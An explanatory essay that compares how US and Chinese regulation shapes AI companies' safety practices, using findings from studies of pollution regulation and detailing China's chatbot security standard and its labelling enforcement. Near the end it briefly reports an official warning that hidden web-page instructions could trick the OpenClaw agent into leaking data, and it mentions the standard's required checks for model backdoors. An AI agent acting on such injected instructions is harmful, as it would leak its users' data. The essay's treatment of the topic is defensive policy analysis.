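# Do national regulatory styles predict how safely AI companies behave? The United States and China compared

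## The question and the two systems in outline

The United States and China, home to the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, regulate those companies differently. In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the government and put it through a security assessment before launch. The United States has no such national requirement and relies on state laws, lawsuits and voluntary arrangements with the federal government. Company safety ratings do not closely match this difference in law, although commentators often infer from it how carefully companies behave. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine AI companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company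 Mistral, which falls under European Union law, all received an F. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic, another American company.

### Style, practice and cause

A country's regulatory style is how it usually makes and enforces rules. It includes who sets the rules, how binding they are, whether they apply before or after a product's release, and which harms they target. A government can be very strict about one harm and lax about another.

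Safety practice is what a company does about the risks of its models, and it has four layers. The first and most visible is what the company promises in public. This includes voluntary commitments, which no law requires, and often a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The second layer is internal testing and staffing, which covers how many people work on safety and whether they run dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something like help design a pathogen. The third is how the models themselves behave, for instance whether a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon. The fourth is release decisions, which include whether a company ships a model at all, to whom, and whether it releases the model with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

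Most of the dispute concerns frontier models and the risks they bring. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Frontier risks are that these models could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or that humans could lose control of them.

A company can look different from one layer to the next. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks and does not publish the results, according to Channing Lee in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. Anyone who grades DeepSeek on public documents will miss that testing. Relying on what leaders say can also make a company look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute warns that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are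 an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

Prediction is also different from causation. A company's country predicts its safety practice if knowing the country helps an outsider guess the practice, for whatever reason. It does help in the July 2026 index. When each of the five American companies is paired with each of the three Chinese ones, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs (the exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and Alibaba). The stronger, causal claim is that the country's rules produce the practice. If so, DeepSeek would come to behave differently if it moved to California with the same staff and budget.

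Many factors other than law could explain those 13 pairs. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, writes that American companies have far more capital and computing power than their Chinese peers. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) points out that technical research on frontier safety also has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China. Either could be a confounder, a factor that differs between the two groups of companies and could itself cause the difference that people credit to national rules. It helps to split the differences among companies into between-country variation, which goes with nationality, and within-country variation, which remains among companies of the same country. Anthropic and xAI are under the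 same federal government but have grades of C+ and F, so the within-country variation is clearly not small.

Companies also influence the rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Chinese government's main document on AI risks. Fortune (March 2025) reported that OpenAI had asked the Trump administration for a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would override state laws. If companies obtain rules that suit what they already do, their behavior will match the rules even if the rules didn't change it.

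### The two systems in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Communist Party organ, is at the centre of the Chinese system. It oversees online content rules, security assessments and filing, the procedure by which a company registers a public-facing AI service before launch. Regulators combine these binding rules with technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together. Many of these standards, marked GB/T, are recommended and not binding on their own, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules. Sheehan calls this the most extensive and detailed body of AI regulation in the world. It began with control of online information and now also covers the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. *AI Safety in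 China #23*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reports that the legislature added an article on AI to the national Cybersecurity Law in October 2025.

The same state is also pushing hard for AI adoption. Lee contrasts the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, which favor control, with two economic ministries tasked with moving quickly. The government's "AI+" plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

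No American agency has a role like the CAC's. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). Courts and existing agencies deal with many other harms after they occur. Federal action has been ad hoc. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Bateman and Leicht (2025) argue in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* drew more attention to Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for cybersecurity to release publicly, and the White House began to change course. Trump was due to sign an order on government testing of new models but cancelled hours before the ceremony because he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. Two weeks later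 he signed a slimmer version, which created a voluntary programme of testing thirty days before release, instead of the ninety days in the earlier draft.

Quaggin, in *Trump’s AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*, read the June order as a shift in a largely laissez-faire approach. Specialists were less sure how much it would do. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, Nitansha Bansal called it a landmark shift toward caution, while Steven Tiell wrote that it would not close a governance gap. A Caixin Global commentary describes the American approach as a dual system, in which the federal government promotes innovation and the states regulate risk.

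"China controls, America leaves alone" is therefore poor shorthand for 2026, because it leaves out which harms each country is strict about. It is partly true. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* grants that the contrast looks like hands-on against hands-off, and adds that each country is treating AI as it earlier treated the internet. But Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Weapons misuse and loss of control appeared in a nonbinding framework, whose third version, released in September 2026, proposes continual safety evaluations and emergency intervention (Carr, 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*). The American state laws, by contrast, are about catastrophic risk. A large developer in California probably has more binding duties on frontier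 risks than one in Hangzhou, though the Chinese company is more heavily regulated on nearly everything else.

For this reason, older comparisons of the two countries need some care. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded 44 government and company documents line by line and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This is good evidence that people in the two countries write about similar worries. However, the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, and deliberately left out sub-national policy, including California's, so they would have missed most of the rules that bind American frontier developers today.

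### The companies

Eleven companies recur in the evidence. The American ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. The Chinese ones are DeepSeek, whose low-cost models wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares in early 2025; Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models; Z.ai, also known as Zhipu; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; ByteDance, which created TikTok; and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat.

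The July 2026 index covers all five American companies on this list but only three of the six Chinese ones: DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud arm and Z.ai. Claims about "Chinese companies" that rest on the index therefore leave out half of the six. Two of those missing, Moonshot and Tencent, are hardly marginal. A discussion of China's position in AI that Ding recommends in *ChinAI #343* took its four speakers from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The companies also differ in what they have to protect. Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have huge older businesses, while Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot mainly develop models. Both countries have companies of each kind, and this difference might matter as much as nationality.

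### Four rival predictions

The simplest expectation is that strict rules make companies safer. Carr argues that much of what American AI leaders now call for, including evaluation, filing and government oversight, already exists in China. In December 2025, The American Bazaar quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Carr mostly cites legal instruments, though, and a legal duty does not show that a company has changed its conduct. The Future of Life Institute provides something closer to evidence, judging that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. The rules may well have raised those ratings, but each company still received only a D- or an F.

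Rules can also be strict about the wrong thing, so a company may work hard to comply without reducing its frontier risks. Lee argues that Chinese developers worry first about political content violations, which can jeopardise future business, and that distant catastrophes are hard to prioritise by comparison. Zhipu described this regulatory pressure in a corporate disclosure quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, warning that regulators might not always find it compliant and that the consequences could be significant. The Chinese word *anquan* further blurs the issue because it means both safety and security. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes Western researchers' belief that the two countries' ideas of safe AI are converging.

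Some findings about models fit this view. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Lee makes a strong version of the argument, that content rules use up attention that would otherwise go to frontier risks. Testing it would require figures on how Chinese companies divide their safety staff. A weaker version is that content rules have no effect on frontier risks.

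If the problem is what the rules target, regulators could change that. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already have the authority and capacity to demand published safety frameworks, as California, New York and the European Union do. Interest in frontier safety is also growing in China. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the subject rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Concordia AI report that Jewish World Review cites, though more papers do not necessarily mean safer company practice.

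Others expect companies to fill the gap that light rules leave. In January 2025 analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that American companies would probably keep their voluntary commitments under Trump, because security testing of unreleased models serves their business, though they might become less open about governance and outside audits. This has proved only partly right. Testing continued, and the Future of Life Institute now ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a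 meaningful safety team in the first place. The remaining effort may not be entirely voluntary, since several companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

The last prediction is that rules matter little compared with competition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the index's panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the capabilities race had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments. Some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges made them depend on what competitors do. Sheehan argues that policy has far less effect than capital, talent and computing power, and notes that China largely caught up with the United States while it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. But he is writing about competitiveness, and rules that don't slow a company down could still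 make it more careful. All four companies that weakened their pause pledges are American, so competition could explain the change, but so could the lack of a law requiring them to keep their pledges.

Several of these accounts predict the same ranking. American companies will score higher on frontier safety if Chinese rules miss frontier risks and American companies address those risks on their own, but also if only money and experience matter. Evidence that breaks practice down by type of harm is more useful than a ranking, since a rule aimed at political content should affect how models handle that content, not how they answer questions about pathogens. Evidence on whether a company changed its practice when a law changed, or when a rival released a stronger model, is also more useful.

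## What studies of other industries found about national regulatory styles

Researchers have compared how countries regulate pollution and workplace safety since at least the 1980s. Most of their studies compare the United States, which had strict, detailed rules and large fines, with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan or Germany, where officials preferred to negotiate. Companies under the stricter system usually did not pollute less, but some of the largest cuts in pollution in these studies came from legal requirements.

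### Stricter law, similar results

The political scientist David Vogel compared British and American environmental policy in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), using technical literature, case studies and scores of interviews with executives. According to Kagan's review of the book, *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (1988), American law set national emission limits and deadlines, with fines of up to $25,000 a day, and both companies and environmental groups often sued the regulators. British statutes were short and broadly worded, and inspectors worked out controls factory by factory and almost never prosecuted. Vogel nonetheless found no clear evidence that either country's policies had worked better. Both had sharply reduced airborne particulates and sulphur dioxide, and fish had returned to the Thames and Lake Erie.

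Part of Vogel's explanation is an "enforcement gap". American agencies could not apply such ambitious rules to every plant, so they granted extensions and exemptions that made the rules milder in practice than on paper. Calling the two countries equally effective takes some judgement, because they worked on different problems (America more on car exhaust, Britain more on protecting green belts). Vogel also thought British executives were more willing to defer to officials. If he was right, the British style might fail with less deferential companies. National styles also change. *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, from the Scholars Strategy Network, reports that American health, safety and environmental rules were typically the strictest in the world from 1960 to 1990, but that many European Union rules have been stricter since.

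A study of coal mining found a similar result. According to Kagan, John Braithwaite found that American law required inspectors to visit each mine at least four times a year and to fine every violation they detected. Inspectors imposed 140,000 fines in 1980. American mines became safer, but not noticeably more so than mines in Britain and France, where inspectors relied on persuasion. Because all three countries regulated their mines, the study offers little evidence about what mine owners would have done with no safety law.

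In *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes* (2000), Marco Verweij found that the factories under the stricter law had the dirtier discharges. He compared factories along the Rhine with those on the American side of the Great Lakes between 1970 and 1998, and interviewed about a hundred people involved. Both regions were rich, democratic and full of steel, chemical and machinery plants. American law required the best available technology from 1984, while German companies needed only "generally accepted technology" until 1990. But American factories were still releasing small amounts of six very persistent poisons in the 1990s. By 1996 Rhine factories had stopped discharging the four man-made ones, and the other two, mercury and lead, were within the water companies' standards. Companies in the Great Lakes states cut their discharges by about 60% from 1988 onwards, while Rhine companies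 cut many pollutants by 80% to 90%.

Verweij's explanation is that Rhine companies invested well beyond what the law required, while Great Lakes companies met only the requirements they had to and fought the others. An official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that about 90% of American water regulations since the 1970s had gone to court. Companies, regulators and campaigners distrusted one another, and executives who thought the limits unfair had little wish to do more than they required.

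Durfee (2002), in *When the Natural World Presents Facts to Political Theorists*, objected that lakes and rivers differ in how they become polluted. Water stays in Lake Superior for about 170 years and in the Rhine for a few weeks, so old pollution remains in the lakes, and much of what enters them now falls from the air. Verweij (2002), in *Rejoinder*, replied that he had compared factory discharges, not water quality. His reply is fair for the American figures, which companies had to report by law, but weaker for the Rhine, where companies published nothing and he had to infer their discharges from river samples.

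Verweij also had no Great Lakes discharge figures from before 1988, so American companies might have made their big cuts earlier. He thought this unlikely, partly because the lakes were still polluted, but Durfee's point about old pollution weakens that reason. Verweij also found that German chemical companies invested twice as much in environmental protection as American ones from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and this evidence does not have the same problem.

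The claim that Rhine companies did more than their own law required is probably more reliable, since it does not involve the lakes. Verweij first reported that by the mid-1980s the river already met standards adopted in 1991 for 18 of 22 pollutants, and later corrected the number to 14. But governments may have chosen standards they knew industry could meet.

### Holding the company or the technology constant

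A comparison of two regions cannot easily separate the effects of the law from those of the companies that happen to be there. Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) addressed this problem by following companies across borders. Nine of its ten case studies each cover a single multinational, and the other covers several chemical companies. Each study compares operations in the United States with similar operations in at least one other rich democracy.

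A Japanese electronics manufacturer, given the pseudonym Q Corp, had factories in the United States and Japan. The environmental manager at the American factory kept a four-foot shelf of material on water pollution rules, and said the Japanese rules would fill a book about an inch thick. The American factory paid two fines of $25,000 for accidental discharges, while the Japanese one never received a citation. Headquarters told both factories to keep discharges at least 10% below the legal limits. Company officials said the treatment systems were basically similar, and the researchers judged pollution control to be more consistently effective in Japan. However, the Japanese factory would not share its actual discharge data, so the comparison relies partly on the company's own account.

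In most of the other cases too, American law was more detailed, more punitive and more expensive to deal with, but the companies generally did not protect the public better in the United States. There were exceptions. Ford's paint shops worked under tighter air pollution controls in the United States than in Germany, while a European regulator demanded more thorough quality checks from a biotechnology company than the American one did.

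This design, which researchers can also try on AI companies, can understate the effect of law. If headquarters applies the strictest country's standard everywhere, two factories in different countries will look alike even though that country's law shaped both. A consultant told the project that probably 75% of big American firms required their foreign subsidiaries to match the environmental performance of their American plants.

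The companies were also large, and the researchers found them through personal contacts. Kagan and Axelrad cite work by Richard Wokutch on car manufacturing that suggests small companies are different. Japanese carmakers had better safety records in their Japanese factories than in their American ones, although Japanese inspectors rarely issued fines. But among small parts suppliers, the Japanese companies did worse than the American ones. Strict enforcement may matter most for companies with little reputation to lose.

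Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton's *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003) instead compared 14 pulp mills, nearly all using the same basic process, in British Columbia, Washington State, Georgia, New Zealand and Australia. The researchers interviewed managers, regulators and activists, and also published the book *Shades of Green* (2003) from the same research. Pulp mills suited the question because the law already required them to measure what they discharged into the water. The table shows organic pollution in 1998–1999, measured by how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays, for the twelve mills with figures.

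| Jurisdiction | Each mill (kg a day) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 993; 1,000; 2,302; 2,549 | 1,711 |
| Washington | 1,271; 1,996; 3,848; 4,726 | 2,960 |
| Georgia | 2,367; 4,663 | 3,515 |
| New Zealand | 1,600; 4,917 | 3,259 |

Emissions vary widely among mills in the same jurisdiction. If variation is measured by adding up the squares of each mill's distance from the overall average, differences between the jurisdictions' averages account for about 26% of the total, and differences among mills in the same jurisdiction account for the rest. The 26% is about what chance would produce, because sorting these twelve mills at random into groups of the same sizes would give 27% on average.

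Twelve mills are too few to rule out an effect of jurisdiction, though. The average in British Columbia is about half that in Georgia, and a larger sample might have shown that the gap is real. But the figures do show that you can't predict a mill's pollution well from its jurisdiction alone.

Management predicted pollution much better. Before analysing the pollution data, the researchers used interviews to place each mill on a scale that ran up to "true believers", who treated environmental performance as a matter of principle. The correlation between a mill's place on the scale and its organic pollution was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Mills run by true believers averaged 1,288 kg of organic pollution a day. The only mill that was fully a "reluctant complier", aiming just for the legal minimum and cutting corners unless watched, emitted 4,726 kg a day.

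Local pressure also seemed to matter. The reluctant mill was the main employer in a small Washington company town. Another Washington mill, under the same laws and agencies, was in full view of a city with active environmental groups, and its environmental manager met most of them two or three times a month. This second mill emitted 1,271 kg a day. But it had begun to listen to activists only after its management changed. A New Zealand mill that responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity had the worst record in the sample for organic pollution.

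Kagan and colleagues could not quantify social pressure, so their argument about it rests on interviews. The effect of management is hard to isolate, because mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have both more ambitious managers and better equipment at the end of the decade. The sample of 14 mills was too small to separate these influences statistically.

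### A floor and what happens above it

The pulp study suggests a model that fits most of these results. The law sets a minimum standard, which rises from time to time. Pressure from neighbours, customers and campaigners, together with managers' attitudes, determines how far a company exceeds that minimum, and profit limits how far it can go. The study describes companies as holding legal, economic and social licences. *Social license and environmental protection*, a related article, defines the social licence as the expectations a company has to meet whether or not they are written into law.

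The nine American and Canadian mills with comparable permits emitted, on average, 38% of the organic pollution that their permits allowed. When nearly every company does better than the law requires, differences in the law will explain little of the difference between companies, even if the law is the reason that none of them is terrible.

The effect of a legal minimum is easier to see when it changes. The United States required pulp mills to install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s. Neither Canada nor British Columbia required this of coastal mills until the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1999, the province's 22 mills cut organic pollution per tonne of pulp by 91%. Greenpeace was campaigning against the industry in the same years, so the law does not account for the whole reduction, but Kagan and colleagues found that companies had made many of their major investments in response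 to pending or expected rules.

Because the coastal mills in British Columbia bought their equipment later, it was newer, and by 1998–1999 they were on average cleaner than the American mills. Someone who looked only at those two years might have concluded that the American rule had no effect.

The landfill case in Kagan and Axelrad is an even cleaner comparison, because the same company ran all the sites. It installed a thicker, double lining under its sites in California and Pennsylvania than under its British and Dutch ones because of a detailed federal standard for linings, not because of the lawsuits and long negotiations typical of the American style. The same book cites a 1983 Washington State law that required new water heaters to be set to a lower temperature at the factory, to prevent burns to small children. Five years later, more than 80% of homes had water at the safe temperature,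 compared with about 20% before, and hospital admissions for tap water burns had fallen sharply.

In all three cases, the rule specified what to install or set, and an inspector could check it. A country's usual regulatory style matters less here than whether it has a specific rule on the harm in question.

Minimum legal requirements also affect how far companies go beyond them. One mill in British Columbia spent $1 billion on new facilities and made pulp without any chlorine, but the paper was cream-coloured and expensive, and losses forced the mill to go back to using some chlorine. Companies rarely do much more than competitors who are not required to match them. A rule that makes every company pay for improvements removes that problem, which is why Kagan and colleagues argue that regulation reassures the leaders as well as restraining the laggards. Disclosure laws also help, since they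 give campaigners information they can use. Mill managers in British Columbia were particularly anxious about a scorecard on which regulators published each plant's performance.

A company can also respond to this pressure only on paper. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account of this practice, which sociologists call decoupling, in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt the formal structures that society expects because this brings legitimacy and resources, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. A factory might write an environmental management plan, appoint someone to look after it, and run the machines exactly as before. The pulp researchers knew that companies could adopt such plans mainly for show, so they rated managers on what they had actually done about particular problems.

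Paperwork can also make a factory look less committed to controlling pollution than it is. Q Corp's American factory treated its waste much as the Japanese factory did, but it was reluctant to write down explicit internal limits on its discharges, perhaps because an opponent could have used them against it in court.

### What carries over to AI

Comparisons of AI companies also need to check how much companies vary within a country before crediting its laws, and not assume that rules that are strict on paper are strict in practice. The floor-and-above model is a reasonable starting point for AI too, except that the legal floor depends on the harm. Every jurisdiction in the pulp industry research regulated the pollutants being measured, so there was a floor everywhere. A Chinese AI company, however, can face strict requirements on political content and almost none on help with biological weapons.

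Other differences make the older findings a weaker guide to AI companies. All of these studies compared rich democracies, where campaigners could sue, protest and organise boycotts. None covered China, so they give little reason to expect social pressure to work the same way on a Chinese company. Kagan and colleagues also expected their conclusions to apply mainly to mature industries that regulators and the public watch closely. A mill that wanted to cut its organic waste could buy treatment equipment that was known to work, and its neighbours could smell the mill. No comparable product exists for preventing loss of control of an AI system, and people who live near a data centre cannot tell when a company has skipped a safety test.

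The largest difference between these industries and AI is in what outsiders can measure. A meter can record the waste that leaves a factory through a pipe, so the pulp researchers could compare what managers told them with measured discharges. Even when the Rhine companies published nothing, Verweij could look for their chemicals downstream, because water companies and governments sampled the river continuously. Outsiders can do something similar with a released AI model by sending it dangerous requests and recording its answers. But this doesn't show how many people worked on the model's safety, which tests the company ran before release, or whether a bad result delayed anything. For most of this information, outsiders depend on documents the company has written about itself, with no independent measurements to check them against.

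## How Chinese rules reach into a company

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a CAC regulation that took effect in August 2023, require a company to file a public chatbot and pass a security assessment before launching it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Measures as the country's first comprehensive regulation of public-facing generative AI. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do, and this easily includes a general chatbot that anyone can use.

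Under Article 4, the provider has to show in the assessment that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individuals' rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. An engineer can't test for most of these directly. The practical details are in a technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

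### Building and testing the chatbot

The standard affects a company long before it has anything to register. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou is gathering text to train a chatbot. Before it collects from any source, its staff must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use that source. Staff must sample again after collection, with the same limit. They must then filter all the data, including data from sources that passed, using keywords, automatic classifiers or manual checks. If the company uses foreign text, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard sets no ratio.

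The standard also covers the people who label the training data. The company must train and test them, and nobody may both label and review data within the same task. Reviewers can check a sample of each batch when the labels teach the model ordinary skills, but at least one reviewer must approve every item when the labels teach it to answer safely.

During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. One suggested method is to keep a bank of questions that tend to draw out bad answers and retest the model on them after every update. The company must also check the model regularly for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that an attacker could use.

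In the main test of the finished model, testers sample its answers, and at least 90% must be free of all 31 types of risk listed in an appendix. According to Zhang and colleagues, these types cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. The test applies to the model's answers before any separate filter removes or changes them, so a company can't rely on a filter to pass it.

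Under the standard, a chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others, so it can't pass by refusing everything. An earlier version, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English, had separate headings for a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a second bank for testing refusals.

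A 90% pass mark is lenient for the most dangerous kinds of question. A model could give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The mark also applies to all 31 types together. If testers spread their questions evenly, a model could fail every question on three of the types (9.7% of the total) and still pass, though assessors may well look at the types separately. A 90% mark suits harms where an occasional failure is tolerable, but it would be far too low for requests for help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer in ten would be a serious problem.

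Parts of the standard specify something an inspector can check, as the American rule on landfill linings does. For example, an official can ask a chatbot questions and count the bad answers. It is much harder to check whether a company sampled its training data, because the official would need the data or have to trust the company's records.

Companies also helped to write the standard. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If DeepSeek's methods now match the standard closely, the company may have changed them to comply or helped to write its existing methods into the standard.

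### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law simply by ignoring it. But the security assessment is compulsory, and an official who carries one out needs more precise criteria than Article 4 provides, which the standard supplies. According to its introduction, one purpose of the standard is to support filing, testing and evaluation, and its scope clause offers it as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft similarly, as a supporting document that gave the Interim Measures more specific and practical requirements.

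A company could in principle ignore the standard and prove its model safe in some other way. It would then have to persuade officials that its method was as good as the standard, and its product would stay off the market until they decided. For most companies, following the standard is surely easier. The European Union has a similar arrangement. Zhang and colleagues explain that its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the binding law.

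How strictly officials apply the standard is less clear. CSET, which also translated the final version, doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete intensely and release new models quickly. China may have an enforcement gap like the one Vogel found in American pollution law. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would need to repeat many of the tests each time, and officials would need to detect any it skipped.

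### After launch

Outsiders can see enforcement more easily once a product is on the market, since a chatbot that fails its assessment may never appear. Much of the visible enforcement in 2026 concerned labels. Four agencies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, jointly issued labelling rules in March 2025, and the rules took effect that September, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They must also embed a hidden label in the file's data to help officials trace who is responsible (China Daily, 2026).

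The technical standard that accompanies these rules is mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654-2025. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that the CAC presented the rules as a way to stop the misuse of generative AI and the spread of false information. Industry was involved in the politics here too. Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi and a deputy in the national legislature, proposed legislation on AI-generated content at that year's annual session.

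In the best-known labelling case of 2026, the CAC announced on 28 April that inspectors had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: Jianying, a video editor sold abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang (Catbox), in which users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng (Dreamina), which generates images and video. The laws the CAC cited included the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures as well as the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). So the Interim Measures still apply to a company after it has launched its product.

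*China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local officials summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. According to Reuters, the regulator gave no details of those penalties, and neither report mentions a fine on the company. A warning does little harm to a business of ByteDance's size. The penalties on individual employees may have had more effect, because they give the people who run a product a personal reason to care about labels.

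Regulators have also acted against users. Chinese authorities removed more than 98,000 social media accounts for publishing unlabelled AI content, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). By early September 2026, a broader campaign against abuses of AI had led to the removal of more than 5.61 million pieces of content and action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to the CAC's own notice, carried by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

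Most of the cases in that notice have little to do with how a company builds its models. Six of the seven groups of examples concern account holders, such as people who used AI to fake disaster scenes, impersonate public figures or rework classic novels with lurid plots. The seventh concerns AI services on which virtual characters produced sexual material and other content harmful to children. The notice lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for services that refuse to correct such problems. A company that co-operates early will probably face only the milder penalties, as ByteDance seems to have done.

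These totals measure how active the regulators were. They can't show that the campaign made AI products safer, because they don't include how much harmful content existed before it or how much remained afterward.

As part of the campaign, the CAC also had the companies behind the main chatbots, ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qianwen) and Baidu (Wenxin), check their own products for content harmful to children and get better at blocking it, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo set entry requirements for developers and retested apps already on sale. In Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, officials gave major platforms compliance advice tailored to each company. This resembles the British style that Vogel described, although these officials can also close a service down.

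### Influence without new rules

Companies often learn what regulators want well before it becomes a requirement. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 developed from a technical document that China's main AI safety standards body (TC260) published in February 2024. A draft of the standard followed in May 2024. A developer had 21 months between the first document and the day the final standard took effect, and a sensible one would have started adapting in that time.

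The CAC guides TC260's work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after issuing rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to make more binding law and kept its influence through the AI risk framework that TC260 updates each year. This account is incomplete, since the binding labelling rules came later. But the frameworks do give companies early information. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the 2025 version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

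Officials can also react to a new product faster than they can write a rule for it. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. On 5 February the industry ministry warned about security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which soon passed a million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing the program, and an industry alliance began testing cloud providers.

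Issue 26 of the newsletter AI Safety in China, which recounts these events, expects them to speed up work on standards for agents. Officials acted almost entirely through warnings, guides and tests, without a new law. The newsletter covers their actions in much more detail than any changes in companies' products, so it is hard to know how much the warnings achieved.

Speeches by senior leaders are another signal, but their effect is easy to overstate. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. Five months later TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Zhang and colleagues note that TC260 had released a draft in December 2024,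 four months before the speech, so Xi's speech didn't start the work, though it may have given it more weight.

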